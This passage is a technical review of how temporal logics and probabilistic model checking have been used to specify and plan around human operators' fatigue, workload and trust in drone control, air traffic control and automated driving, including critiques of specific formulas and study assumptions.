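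At checkpoints, the model also assigns a fixed probability to each road the operator could choose. This is necessary because a single strategy settles every open choice in an MDP. If the operator's choice were left open, the synthesis algorithm would make that choice too, and would always pick the road that suited the drone.

### Routes and mission times

The requirements concern only the mission. One is to cover all six waypoints in the shortest expected time, and another is to visit three of them on the least fuel. In the notation of probabilistic temporal logic, a time requirement might be

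$$E_{\leq 500}(F\,\text{covered})$$

which means that the expected time until the drone has covered its waypoints is at most 500 units. Flying one road segment takes 60 units and circling a waypoint takes 10.

Missions finish sooner when the operator is more proficient, has a smaller gap between low-workload and high-workload accuracy, tires later, or loses less accuracy when tired. Feng and colleagues found that fatigue shifted the results less than accuracy did, and a rough calculation shows why. An operator with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 averages 0.85, and so needs about 1.2 attempts per waypoint when fresh and about 1.7 when tired, with f = 0.7. The extra half-circuit takes 5 time units, which is small compared with the 60 for a stretch of road. An operator with accuracies of 0.2 and 0.1, the least proficient they considered, needs 6.7 attempts even when fresh.

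The operator's road preferences matter most. Suppose the drone starts at waypoint 1 and must visit waypoints 1, 2 and 6 using the least fuel. If the operator always avoids restricted zones, the best plan is to visit waypoint 6, return to waypoint 1 and then visit waypoint 2, which uses 8 units of fuel. If the operator tends to take the road through a zone, the best plan is to visit waypoint 2 and then go straight to waypoint 6, which uses 5 units.

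When two goals conflict, the method computes every compromise in which neither goal can be improved without worsening the other. For the same three waypoints, an operator with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 can finish in about 400 time units with 0.75 expected visits to restricted zones, or can avoid the zones entirely if allowed at least 1,040 time units. The operator picks one of these compromises, and the software synthesizes the matching flight plan.

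### Leaving the operator's choices open

An operator may send the drone somewhere for a reason nobody foresaw, so fixed probabilities for road choices are a strong assumption. Feng and colleagues therefore built a second version as a stochastic game, which has chance events like an MDP but has two players. The drone's controller must do as well as it can whatever roads and angles of approach the operator chooses.

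An operator with complete freedom to choose roads could send the drone around the same three waypoints forever, which makes the worst case absurd. To prevent this, the model includes a delegation probability, the chance that the operator lets the drone pick the next road. This probability does not depend on a particular map, so it is easier to estimate from training records than a preference for one road over another.

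If the operator never delegates, the guaranteed expected time is around 3,500 units, compared with about 400 for the fastest plan with fixed probabilities. If the operator delegates at least 40% of the time, it falls to roughly 300 to 500 units, even if the operator is tired from the start.

At a checkpoint with three roads, each possible habit of the operator is a point in a triangle whose corners mean "always take this road". The MDP assumes one point, and the game without delegation allows the whole triangle. A designer with some data can take a middle course and allow a smaller triangle around the habits seen in practice. This gives a stronger guarantee than allowing the whole triangle, and a more robust one than assuming a single point. The guarantee holds only while the operator stays inside the smaller triangle. Like the 10-second takeover, this limit is an assumption about a person,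 but the designer can use data to widen or narrow it.

The game leaves only the operator's choices of road and angle open. Accuracy, workload and fatigue still follow fixed probabilities, so planning for the worst case does not protect against an operator who tires sooner than the model predicts.

### The case for ordinary formulas

This work is a good argument against inventing a specification language for systems with people in the loop. The formulas do not mention the drone operator, so a mission planner can write the same requirement for a trainee and a veteran and change only the numbers in the model. The formulas also have a settled meaning, and Feng and colleagues could check them with existing software: PRISM, a standard model checker for probabilistic systems, and its extension PRISM-games. PRISM can handle MDPs with up to 10 billion states, so a model with 60,000 is small. A new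 logical operator for fatigue would need a definition and algorithms before anyone could check a formula that used it.

Nor does ordinary logic prevent a designer from writing requirements about fatigue. The designer labels every state with k ≥ N as "tired" and writes, in PCTL,

$$P_{\geq 0.95}(\neg\text{tired}\;\,U\;\text{covered})$$

The requirement is that, with probability at least 0.95, the drone covers its waypoints before the operator becomes tired. Suppose N is 10, the drone passes each of the six waypoints once, and the operator's accuracy averages 0.85. The operator then has nine attempts to get six good pictures and succeeds with probability about 0.97, so the requirement holds.

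A requirement on workload would be less useful here, because workload in this model is a coin toss that the drone's actions cannot affect. A limit on workload needs a model in which the controller's choices change it.

Topcu, one of the co-authors, still listed developing languages for specifying shared control among the challenges on a poster for a later project.

### Where the probabilities come from

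Feng and colleagues had no data on real operators, so they invented numbers consistent with the trends in the literature. They propose that designers could eventually get such numbers from training logs and interviews, and keep a library of individual operators' habits.

The results are sensitive to these numbers. In the fatigue example, if the operator's average accuracy is 0.80 instead of 0.85, the chance of finishing before becoming tired falls from 0.97 to 0.91, and the requirement fails. A designer would need a lot of data to tell those two operators apart. Wrong probabilities for the operator's choice of road can also ruin a plan. If the drone follows the 5-unit fuel plan with the cautious operator in charge, the operator sends it down a different road from the planned one at waypoint 2.

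More data would not fix the model's structure. Fatigue in the model depends on the number of tasks, so an operator who has watched an empty road for two hours is as fresh as one who has just sat down, although the study behind the discount factor measured a decline over time. The model also requires accuracy to be at least as good under low workload as under high workload, so it cannot represent an operator who does badly from boredom. A designer could add clocks and rest breaks, but each would make the model larger and need its own data.

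In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues (2019) collected data on how well people can check a drone's reported position by comparing its camera picture with a map. In an experiment with 36 participants and 641 attempts, people who compared road patterns were wrong 15.0% of the time, those who relied on landmarks 19.3%, and those who relied on terrain 20.4%. In a survey, participants rated 100 pairs of locations for similarity, and the researchers trained a program on the ratings to predict how likely an operator is to judge correctly at any point on the map. They then used PRISM-games to plan a route and choose the best moments to ask for a check.

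These probabilities are based on people's ratings of similarity, which measure accuracy on the job only indirectly. The model omits the operator's skill and current workload, and it leaves out fatigue by assuming that repeating the task does not affect accuracy. Elfar and colleagues state that their method guarantees a limit on workload, but it can bound only the number of location checks, which is task load. Their analysis also shows that this limit can't be too low, because the drone needed more than four checks to have any guaranteed chance of reaching its target in the worst case.

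### When nobody can see the fatigue

In Feng and colleagues' model, the controller can always determine whether the operator is tired by counting tasks. In reality, the threshold N differs between people and between days, and the count k starts at zero even for an operator who slept badly. To account for this, the controller would have to keep a belief state for tiredness and update it from the pictures.

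A single picture is weak evidence of whether the operator is tired. If the operator's accuracy averages 0.85 when fresh and about 0.6 when tired, and the controller initially puts the probability of tiredness at 50%, one bad picture raises it to 73% and a second in a row raises it to 88%. By then the operator may already have been tired for some time. The bad pictures could equally be due to haze, which a real controller would also have to consider.

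The PCTL formula about fatigue is still either true or false in the model, but finding a controller becomes much harder, as it does with any hidden state. Elfar and colleagues had the same problem with the drone's true position, which the drone does not know. In a standard game every player sees everything, so the computed strategy could use the true position. They solved this by reordering the moves, so that the drone commits to several moves before the model determines where it went.

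The reordering makes the model grow quickly as the number of moves before a check increases. With three moves, the model had 948 states and took under 3 seconds to build. With eight, it had 2.2 million states and took about an hour and a half. The reordering also relies on a successful check revealing the drone's exact position, after which the game starts afresh, but no equivalent test reveals exactly how tired a person is.

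PCTL also cannot directly express some requirements about hidden fatigue. It can limit the probability that the operator is tired, calculated over all possible missions, but it cannot refer to the drone's confidence at a given moment. A rule such as "ask for a second opinion whenever the drone's estimated probability that the operator is tired reaches 70%" therefore needs either another layer of labelled states or a richer logic. A driver's trust in a car is also hidden and raises the same problem.

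### Staying close to the operator's commands

*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen, Topcu and colleagues, 2019) addresses a different problem, that automation can meet the specification by ignoring the person. A drone that takes over completely may well be safe, but research cited in the paper found that people usually prefer to keep as much control as possible. The method therefore looks for the drone behaviour that meets the formula while differing as little as possible from what the operator would have done.

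The operator appears as a strategy $\sigma_h$, which gives the probability of each command in each situation. The method computes a repaired strategy $\sigma_{ha}$ that solves

$$\min_{\sigma_{ha}}\; \max_{s,\,a}\; |\sigma_h(s,a) - \sigma_{ha}(s,a)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\varphi) \geq \beta$$

Here s is a situation, a is a command, $\varphi$ is the temporal logic formula and $\beta$ is the probability with which it must hold. The algorithm minimises the largest change in the probability of any command in any situation. It guesses a limit on this change and checks whether any strategy within the limit satisfies the formula, halving the range of guesses each time until the result is accurate enough. During the mission, the software blends the operator's commands with its own to produce the repaired behaviour.

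Neither LTL nor PCTL can express the closeness requirement, because it compares two strategies and a formula in either logic describes the behaviour of a single strategy. The requirement therefore has to be specified separately from the formula.

To obtain the operator's strategy, Cubuktepe and colleagues had three people fly a simulated drone that had to visit three regions in turn, over and over, while avoiding two enemy aircraft and the restricted zones. From their commands, a program inferred how much each person weighed the distances to enemies, zones and targets, and turned this into probabilities. For each leg of the tour, the requirement was

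$$P_{\geq 0.7}\big((\neg\text{crash} \wedge \neg\text{zone})\;U\;\text{target}\big)$$

so that with probability at least 0.7 the drone reaches the next region without crashing or entering a zone. The operator's strategy achieved this only about half the time. The repaired strategy met the requirement, and no command's probability changed by more than 0.038. If the operator turned left 60% of the time in some situation, the assisted drone did so between 56.2% and 63.8% of the time. An older method, which repaired the strategy step by step, changed at least one probability by 0.418. The new method took 749 seconds on a model with 15,625 states, against 481 for the older one. When the required probability was 0.9, the new method needed a maximum change of 0.093, and the older method found no solution within an hour.

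The drone departed further from the operator's commands when it also had to reach the next region within a given expected number of steps. The table gives the largest change in any command's probability under this deadline.

| Expected time limit | Required probability 0.7 | Required probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 steps | 0.054 | 0.100 |
| 40 steps | 0.126 | 0.163 |
| 20 steps | 0.380 | 0.598 |

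A designer can use the deviation to see when a specification requires the software to do more than assist the operator. At a deviation of 0.598, the software is close to flying the drone itself in at least one situation.

Even with a small deviation, the operator may not feel in control. The deviation concerns probabilities, so the drone can still completely override a particular command, perhaps the one the operator cared about most. Cubuktepe and colleagues compared the strategies by computation and did not measure whether participants noticed or welcomed the help. They also assumed that the operator gives commands as if there were no assistance and never adapts to it. The strategy does not change over time, so it does not account for fatigue either.

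The researchers tested the effect of an inaccurate operator model. Changing the operator's probabilities by up to 0.1 changed the repaired strategy by up to 0.170, and a change of 0.5 altered it by 0.506. The new strategy stayed about as close to the altered operator as the old one had been to the original. The method works about equally well for different operators, but the controller it produces for one may be wrong for another. The researchers estimate that they would need 1,060 demonstrations from a person to be 99% sure that the learned strategy's chance of meeting the specification is within 0.05 of the real one.

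### One operator, eighty robots

A later paper, *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that lets one person supervise a fleet of robots. Missions are LTL formulas, and the operator can add or cancel a mission, change its deadline or priority, or move robots between missions while they are under way. In simulation, 80 robots finished 32 tasks made up of 482 subtasks in about three minutes, and the software took 0.36 seconds on average to replan. When the operator made two requests that could not both be met, the system displayed the conflict and prompted the operator to choose between them.

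Wang and colleagues do not specify, model or measure the operator's load. Their planner minimises the average time to complete a mission and treats the operator's requests as inputs it must satisfy. In the simulated run, the operator moved one robot, cancelled a task and moved another robot within a few seconds, about 25 seconds after the start. The formulas do not limit how often the system may need a person to do this, and Wang and colleagues report no study of whether people can sustain this pace.

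Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the operator's workload in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*. Their system also uses LTL for missions and rules, while a language model breaks each task into steps, which the operator checks and corrects. In a simulated emergency at a chemical plant, one operator supervised 40 robots and used the interface 140 times in 11 minutes, an average of once every 4.7 seconds.

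They then had 18 volunteers, three with professional expertise, work with the system and also plan manually. With the system, the average number of interactions fell from 3.49 to 0.79, and ratings on the NASA workload questionnaire fell by 49%. Their abstract describes this 49% as a fall in physiological stress, but the stress estimate in the results, based on heart rate and skin conductance, fell by only 11.2%, so the measures again differed. Heart rate and skin conductance both rose when a resource was missing and the volunteer had to send robots to look for another.

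These measurements came after the design and did not influence it. The LTL formulas cover the order of rescues, fires and repairs, and the scheduler minimises completion time. Because the software already records every interaction, the designers could have added a rule that it never ask the operator for more than, for example, five decisions in a minute. This rule would require a count of requests and evidence for the chosen limit, but no workload sensor or fatigue model.

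## Limits on workload in air traffic control and drone crews

A rule that software may ask an operator for at most five decisions a minute treats every decision alike, even though choosing which of two fires to fight first takes more thought than confirming that a robot has arrived. A designer can instead give each kind of task a weight, based on how much it demands of the operator, and limit the total weight per minute. The rule then comes closer to limiting workload rather than task load, which is just the number of tasks.

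### The last sixty seconds

Suppose an air traffic controller may receive tasks with a total weight of at most 10 in any 60-second window. Tasks of weight 4, 3, 5 and 4 arrive at seconds 10, 35, 55 and 80. The first three arrive within 45 seconds and total 12, which breaks the limit, and the same is true of the last three. If the software can delay the third task until second 100, the heaviest window contains only the third and fourth tasks, which total 9. The third task could arrive as early as second 95, when the second task is 60 seconds old and drops out of the window.

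Plain LTL cannot directly state this limit, because its propositions are only true or false and it cannot add. A designer working in one-second steps could list every forbidden pattern of arrivals, but the list would be long. For tasks of weight 4 alone, any three in one window break the limit, and there are 1,711 ways to place the second and third after the first.

The usual solution is to do the addition in the model. The designer adds a variable, *load*, which rises by a task's weight when the task arrives and falls by the same amount 60 seconds later. The requirement is then short:

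$$G(\text{load} \leq 10)$$

The model must record when each recent task arrived so that it can subtract the task's weight at the right time. If the possible weights are 3, 4 and 5 and at most one task arrives each second, 152,991 histories of the last minute stay within the limit. In the worst case, the rest of the model grows by that factor. With ten-second steps and at most one task per step, there are only 234 histories, but the timing is much coarser.

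Alternatively, the designer can use a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks that it can reset and compare with fixed numbers. One clock for each task in the window is enough, and three clocks cover every schedule that respects the limit, because four tasks would total at least 12. Some logics include running totals in the language, so a formula can limit a total directly. These logics are harder to check, and some have no general checking algorithm. Signal temporal logic (STL) cannot compute the total, but if the model supplies *load* as a signal, STL can give the margin. The original schedule exceeds the limit by 2, and the repaired one is 1 below it.

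### Where the weights come from

In *Modeling Human Workload in Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Moore, Ivie and colleagues (2014) tried to derive a person's workload from the way a crew organises its work. They studied a crew that uses a drone to search for people lost in the wilderness, and modelled seven actors as state machines: the drone, its operator, an analyst who watches the video, the screens the operator and analyst use, a mission manager, and the wider search that the drone team serves. The machines form a network because one actor's output is another's input, and the researchers labelled the links as visual or auditory.

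The model produces three measures for each person at each step. Resource load reflects the signals reaching the person, and should be high when several arrive through the same sense. Decision load reflects how many moves the person could make next. Temporal load reflects how long the current move takes. This measure is based on the assumption that people work at a constant rate, so harder tasks take longer.

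Moore and colleagues used Java Pathfinder, a model checker for Java programs, to record these measures in two missions. On an uneventful flight, the load stayed low to moderate for 40 time steps, apart from a rise while the team exchanged the information it needed to start. It then climbed sharply as the screens and their users began exchanging information constantly. In the other mission, the battery failed and the operator could not land the drone before it crashed. Temporal load jumped at once but returned to normal within five steps. A second, unexpected spike led the researchers to a bug in their simulator.

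The researchers compared these profiles only with their own expectations of such missions, and left experiments with people for later. They did not check a limit on workload, and it is hard to see what limit they could have set, because the measures have no units and they scaled the plots separately for each category. A rule that load stay below 80% of a mission's highest value would mean something different from one mission to the next.

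Stocker, Rungta and colleagues (2015) added weights to this scheme in *An Approach to Quantify Workload in a System of Agents*. At each moment of a simulation, their software adds up the weights of the signals a person is receiving, the choices they are considering and the tasks they have in progress. People who know the job supply the weights. For a driving example, the researchers averaged six drivers' ratings on a scale from 0 to 5. For an airliner's final approach, they used an experienced pilot's weights.

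One study compared a normal crew of two with a lone pilot helped by an operator on the ground, over 12 simulated landings each.

| Load on the pilot flying | Two pilots | One pilot and ground operator |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual load, average | 1.83 | 2.36 |
| Perceptual load, average peak | 13.9 | 18.5 |
| Temporal load, average | 2.53 | 2.61 |
| Temporal load, average peak | 5 | 5 |
| Times temporal load reached its peak | 16.7 | 20.7 |

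The lone pilot has to talk more, because the ground operator cannot see the cockpit or feel the aircraft move. A requirement that caps temporal load at 5 would hardly distinguish the two crews, although the lone pilot reaches that level more often. A limit on how often the load may peak in a given period would distinguish them, but it again needs a counter in the model.

Stocker and colleagues call their result potential workload to distinguish it from the workload a particular person feels. It assumes a fixed level of expertise. They count the three categories equally in the total and state that no theory of workload supports this choice. The total is therefore task load weighted by expert opinion. That may be good enough to compare two designs, but it is weak support for an absolute limit such as 10.

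### Five seconds at Schiphol

In *Using Formal Methods to Reason About Taskload and Resource Conflicts*, Houser, Ma and colleagues (2018) considered only task load and checked formulas about it, which they describe as a first for formal verification. They simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, with a pilot for each and one air traffic controller. Their software turns a short stretch of one run into a timed automaton, and a model checker searches for other ways the same tasks could unfold. The software then converts what the checker finds into a new scenario, which the analyst can run in the detailed simulator.

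Each person in the model has one queue for active tasks and another for tasks that are waiting, either because the person has not started them or because something more important interrupted them. Task load is all the tasks in both queues. Each person can have at most two active tasks and three waiting ones. The total of five is the low end of the old rule of thumb that people can hold seven items in memory, plus or minus two.

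Overload means that more than three tasks are waiting, so the formula that forbids it is

$$G(\text{doing} \rightarrow \text{waiting} \leq 3)$$

Here "doing" is true when people are working and false while the model is sorting new tasks into queues, when the counts may briefly exceed the limit. The number waiting is a sum, so the model computes it outside the temporal operators, adding 1 for each task in the list that this person has waiting.

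Houser and colleagues write such formulas in the hope that they will fail. When the checker finds a run that breaks the formula, that run shows step by step how the overload comes about. To find a schedule without overload, they assert that none exists. In simplified form:

$$G\,\neg\big((\text{waiting} \leq 3)\;U\;\text{end}\big)$$

A run that breaks this formula reaches the end of the period without overload.

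Another formula requires that no task wait longer than a set time, since people forget interrupted tasks. A further one requires that no one use data while someone else is changing it, as when a controller manages an aircraft's progress while its pilot redirects it. In the paper, this last formula has "or" between the two tasks, which would forbid either from ever happening, but the explanation shows that "and" is meant.

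| Question | Answer | Steps searched | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the controller be overloaded? | Yes | 10 | 17 seconds |
| Can the controller avoid overload? | Yes | 20 | 480 seconds |
| Can the controller and the first pilot clash over data? | Yes | 10 | 11 seconds |

The researchers then fed the schedule without overload back into the simulator. The tasks ran at their new times and the overload disappeared.

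The test covered only the first 5 seconds of a 676-second run, with nine human tasks, six of them the controller's. The method lets an analyst vary the timing of tasks, typically by one to three seconds, but the researchers left this out of the test, so the checker could explore only different orders among tasks of equal priority. Search time grew exponentially with the number of steps. Modelling the controller alone cut the longest search from 480 to 113 seconds, but the growth was still exponential. A search to a fixed depth also cannot prove that overload never happens, so the analyst extends the search until a violation turns up or until satisfied that none will.

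The answer to the first question also depends heavily on the limit of three waiting tasks. With two tasks under way, the controller counts as overloaded only when four more are waiting, which requires all six of the controller's tasks at once. If the limit had been four, overload would have been impossible in this stretch of the simulation. The researchers chose the queue sizes themselves because the original simulation had none, and they treated every task as lasting one second. They acknowledge that these durations are not necessarily realistic, since the aim was to show that the method works.

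### Too little to do

Software can most easily keep a person's workload under an upper limit by giving them nothing to do, just as a car can meet a takeover deadline by never asking for a takeover. But idle operators can lose vigilance and make errors, so Houser and colleagues' formulas can be used to search for low workload as well as high.

Research on vigilance began in the Second World War, when sonar operators missed weak signals towards the end of a watch. Wang and Pinto cite later work that found that staying vigilant is itself demanding. A controller watching an empty sky for two hours may therefore have a very low task load and a high workload. A ceiling on rated workload might catch this, but a ceiling on task load never will. A requirement that counts tasks needs a floor as well:

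$$G(4 \leq \text{load} \leq 10)$$

The floor changes which repair is best in the worked example. Holding the third task back until second 100 leaves a total of only 3 between second 70, when the first task drops out of the window, and second 80, when the next task arrives. The software could instead hold back the second task, which has a weight of 3, until second 115.

| Schedule | Highest total | Lowest total between seconds 10 and 140 |
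|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 4 |
| Third task moved to second 100 | 9 | 3 |
| Second task moved to second 115 | 9 | 4 |

Only the last schedule stays within the band, but it makes one task wait 80 seconds instead of 45.

A minimum workload is harder to guarantee than a maximum, because software can delay tasks but cannot make aircraft appear. On a quiet night, the minimum is realisable only if the system can give the person work that the automation would otherwise do. Even then, the person may be bored. Wang and Pinto report that the prevailing view attributes boredom to monotonous, repetitive tasks that need constant attention, and a stream of identical confirmations would fit that description while keeping the load above 4.

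### Enforcing a limit during a shift

A model checker has to consider every possible history of the last minute. Software that enforces the limit while people work stores only the history that occurred, so the check takes very little computation. Before releasing a task, the software adds the task's weight to those of the last minute's tasks and holds the task back if the total would exceed 10.

*Using machine learning and real-time workload assessment* (Monfort, Sibley and Coyne, 2016) describes a future in which several drone operators share a fleet and the system continuously monitors each operator's task load. Sharing matters because some tasks cannot wait. If the third task in the example is a warning that two aircraft are converging, a delay of 40 seconds may be fatal, so the software must break the workload limit or give the task to someone else. If nobody else is free, a specification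 that includes both the limit and a deadline for the warning is unrealisable, so the designer has to decide in advance which of the two to relax.

Organisations that fly fleets often use a simpler measure, the number of drones per operator. *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (2025) questions whether this ratio drives workload when delivery drones are highly automated. In principle, a weighted total would handle that case better, because ten drones that fly themselves would add nothing to the load until one needed help. A cap on the ratio would count all ten from the start.

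### Are these folk models?

The band from 4 to 10 makes sense only if workload is a real quantity that a requirement can limit. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, doubted that such concepts had a scientific basis. Their main example was complacency, the idea that operators grow careless when automation is reliable. They argued that explaining a missed alarm by complacency replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things researchers can measure. They also argued that no observation could prove such an explanation wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. They advised researchers to study people's performance and pay less attention to uncertain states of mind.

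In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended workload, situation awareness and trust against the charge that all three were folk models. They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure each concept through behaviour, physiology and ratings, supplemented by computational models. They also argued that the concepts are falsifiable and distinct from performance.

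The two positions lead to different formulas. A designer who sides with Dekker and Hollnagel would specify only what an observer can record, such as whether the controller answers every call within 20 seconds. An observer could count the waiting tasks in Houser and colleagues' overload formula, so only its limit of three is a claim about the controller's mind.

A designer who agrees with Parasuraman and colleagues could also limit a mental state, provided that the requirement names the instrument used to measure it. Operators can mask a rising workload by trying harder, so a requirement on response time may give no warning. Mental states may deteriorate before response times do. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task lost about 20% of their situation awareness as workload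 rose.

This argument holds only if workload predicts trouble, and the evidence that it does is poor. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, tabulated ten performance measures from earlier studies of demanding tasks, each with at least 100 participants. People who rated their workload higher performed reliably worse on only four of the ten. The strongest correlation was −0.35, so ratings accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in performance. Among 173 people driving a simulator under fatiguing conditions, the correlations of rated workload with lane keeping and with speed of response to hazards were 0.00 and 0.02.

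In one study that Matthews and colleagues cite, workload ratings and readings from five physiological sensors were largely independent of one another. Heart rate usually varies less from beat to beat when workload is high, but in some studies harder tasks made it vary more. The measures may work better when researchers follow the same person over time, which is closer to what a monitoring system would do. They work much worse when a single threshold is applied to everyone.

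Matthews and colleagues suggest either working out which separate things the different instruments measure, or treating a workload score as a practical tool, justified wherever it predicts something important, such as errors. *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015) criticizes the second approach because it turns concepts into mathematics, which needs to be consistent only with itself. A formula such as $G(\text{load} \leq 10)$ is open to this criticism, because a model checker can prove that a schedule satisfies it even if the number 10 has nothing to do with when controllers make mistakes. The practical approach is still more useful for a specification, provided someone has tested the threshold on the job in question. The studies that Matthews and colleagues review give little reason to expect a threshold from a nuclear control room to work for drone operators, since the pattern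 of physiological responses differed between the two.

In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) take the criticism further and object to treating people as components of work systems at all. Formal models do this literally. In Houser and colleagues' model, the controller is a pair of queues and can postpone a task but cannot ask a colleague for help or put an aircraft in a holding pattern. If real controllers use such options when traffic builds, the model will produce overloads that they would have avoided.

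## A self-driving car required to keep its driver's trust

A driver who distrusts an automated car may take the wheel unnecessarily, and one who trusts it too much may not take over when it is about to fail. A designer might therefore want to include trust in the specification, as others have tried to do with workload. Software cannot count trust the way it counts waiting tasks, so the specification has to refer to an estimate of trust.

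In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023) put a requirement on trust into a temporal logic formula. They computed car routes that should satisfy the formula as often as possible and tested them on 21 people in a driving simulator. Earlier planners had treated trust only as something that affects performance. One co-author, Lu Feng, led the work on the drone operator who tires and took part in two earlier studies of drivers' trust.

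### Recording trust and planning around it

For Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2019), in *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving*, temporal logic was a way to search recordings. Nineteen students each took 16 three-minute drives in a simulator and pressed buttons on the steering wheel to raise or lower their trust on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then wrote patterns in signal temporal logic (STL) and counted the drives that matched. One pattern was a hazard with no alarm, followed by a fall in trust within 10 seconds:

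$$F(\text{hazard} \wedge \neg\text{alarm} \wedge F_{[0,10]}\,\text{trust falls})$$

Trust fell within 10 seconds of at least one of the four hazards in 51 of the 76 drives in which the alarms stayed silent (67%), and in 117 of the 228 drives in which they worked (51%). Trust fell after 25% of false alarms and rose after 19%. A formula that checks whether one event follows another can't show that the first caused the second, and it places no requirement on the car.

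The next step was to use the driver's trust in planning. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021), Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues showed 100 online participants videos from the driver's seat of a car approaching a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck in the next lane. In each of nine trials, participants said whether they would take over, watched what followed, and answered four questions about their trust. The average of the four answers was their trust rating, from 1 to 7.

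From these answers the researchers fitted two models. In the first, the next trust rating is a linear function of the present one plus random noise, with different coefficients for each type of incident and for whether the driver took over. Trust tended to rise when the driver left the car alone, and to stay level or fall when the driver took over. The second model predicts takeovers. It turns trust into c, the driver's estimate of the chance that the car will cope, and then gives the probability that the driver leaves the car alone. For a pedestrian it is

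$$P(\text{leave alone}) = S\big(3c - 9(1-c)\big), \qquad S(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The researchers chose 3 and −9 as the rewards for success and failure. A driver who thinks the car has a 0.9 chance of success leaves it alone 86% of the time, and one who thinks the chance is 0.6 leaves it alone 14% of the time.

The second model overestimates how often drivers take over for the truck. Its rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the number inside S is c, which lies between 0 and 1. The model therefore predicts a takeover at between 27% and 50% of trucks, whatever the driver's trust. When the researchers put 22 people in a simulator, nobody took over for the truck. If each person had a 27% chance of taking over, the probability of that result would have been about one in a thousand.

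The same simulator test compared two routes with the same three incidents in opposite orders. The planner that used trust put the truck first and the pedestrian last. The planner that ignored trust put the pedestrian first, and its drivers' trust immediately dropped sharply. The 11 people on the trust-based route scored significantly higher on the planner's reward. However, manual driving earned zero and the simulated car never failed, so a higher score meant fewer takeovers. The rewards are also lenient towards the automation. Success earns 3 and hitting a pedestrian earns −9, so a car that hit one pedestrian in four would average zero, the same as a driver who always took over.

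### Trust as a hidden state

Yu and colleagues reused both fitted models. Their car drives around a town with 12 intersections and can enter each from three directions, which gives 36 positions. Trust has seven levels, so there are 252 combinations of position and trust. At each step the car chooses a road, then observes which incident occurred, whether the driver took over and whether the car succeeded. The driver's next trust level depends on the current level and these three observations.

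The car can observe its position but not the driver's trust, so the model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The belief state b is a list of seven probabilities, one for each trust level, that add up to 1.

Suppose the car thinks trust is either 2 or 6, with a probability of 50% each. At an obstacle, drivers with trust 2 take over 70% of the time and drivers with trust 6 take over 20% of the time. If this driver takes over, the probability that trust is 6 drops to 0.10 / 0.45, or 22%. If the driver does nothing, it rises to 0.40 / 0.55, or 73%. The incident may also change the driver's trust, so the car then applies the fitted probabilities of moving from one level to another. With o for the observation, and leaving out the car's position, the full update is

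$$b'(v) = \frac{\sum_u b(u)\,P(o \mid u)\,T(u,o,v)}{\sum_u b(u)\,P(o \mid u)}$$

where $P(o \mid u)$ is the probability of the observation at trust level u, and $T(u,o,v)$ is the probability that trust then moves from u to v.

Yu and colleagues instead print an update that sums over every observation the car could have made, so the belief is the same whether or not the driver grabbed the wheel. In the example, before any change in trust, it would stay at 50% in both cases. The later steps of their method use the observation the car received, so the mistake is probably confined to this equation.

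Even with the right equation, a driver who leaves the car alone because they are reading a message also raises the estimate to 73%.

### A logic that refers to the estimate

PCTL cannot refer to the car's estimate of trust at a given moment, just as it could not refer to the drone's estimate of fatigue. Jones, Schwager and Belta (2013), in *Technical Report: Distribution Temporal Logic*, introduced a logic that can. Its formulas contain two kinds of basic statement. A state predicate concerns the true state, hidden or not, such as "trust is 1". A belief predicate concerns the belief state and has the form f(b) < 0, where f is any function that turns a belief state into a number. The rule that a drone should ask for a second opinion once it is more than 70% sure that its operator is tired becomes

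$$G\big((0.7 - b(\text{tired}) < 0) \rightarrow X\,\text{ask}\big)$$

Jones and colleagues gave the example of someone who flips one of three biased coins and must work out which one it is. A sensible rule is to keep flipping until the uncertainty falls below a limit, then name the most likely coin. An older logic for hidden states, POCTL*, cannot express this rule because it can compare a probability with a fixed number but cannot compare two hypotheses or measure the overall uncertainty.

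Yu and colleagues use the "co-safe" version of the logic, in which a finite part of a run is enough to show that the run satisfies a formula. This version has "next", "eventually" and "until" but not "always", so it excludes the rule about the drone, which begins with G. *Barrier Functions for Multiagent-POMDPs with DTL Specifications* (2020) adds "always" to express safety requirements. A car journey ends, so "until the car arrives" can usually replace "always".

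Jones and colleagues showed how to calculate, after a run, the probability that the run satisfied a formula. They left for later the harder problem of finding a controller that maximizes this probability, which Yu and colleagues took up.

### Checking the printed formula

The example requirement has three parts. The car must visit three intersections in order. The driver's trust must never be lower than 2. When the car reaches the last intersection, the likelihood that trust is 6 or 7 must be at least 0.5. With "stop" for each intersection, the printed formula is

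$$(\neg\text{low})\;U\;F\big(\text{stop}_1 \wedge F(\text{stop}_2 \wedge F(\text{stop}_3 \wedge \text{high}))\big)$$

where "low" and "high" are the belief predicates

$$\text{low}:\; 1 - b(1) < 0 \qquad\qquad \text{high}:\; 0.5 - \big(b(6)+b(7)\big) < 0$$

The formula has two errors, and either one alone removes the requirement that trust must not be low along the way.

The first is in the use of "until". Jones and colleagues define $A\;U\;B$ to hold at a moment $i$ if B holds at some moment $j \ge i$ and A holds at every moment from $i$ up to but not including $j$. Let B be $F\,C$, "eventually C".

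- If $F\,C$ holds at the start, choose j to be the start itself. There are no earlier moments at which A has to hold, so $A\;U\;F\,C$ holds too.
- If $A\;U\;F\,C$ holds at the start, then $F\,C$ holds at some moment j. C therefore holds at j or later, so $F\,C$ also holds at the start.

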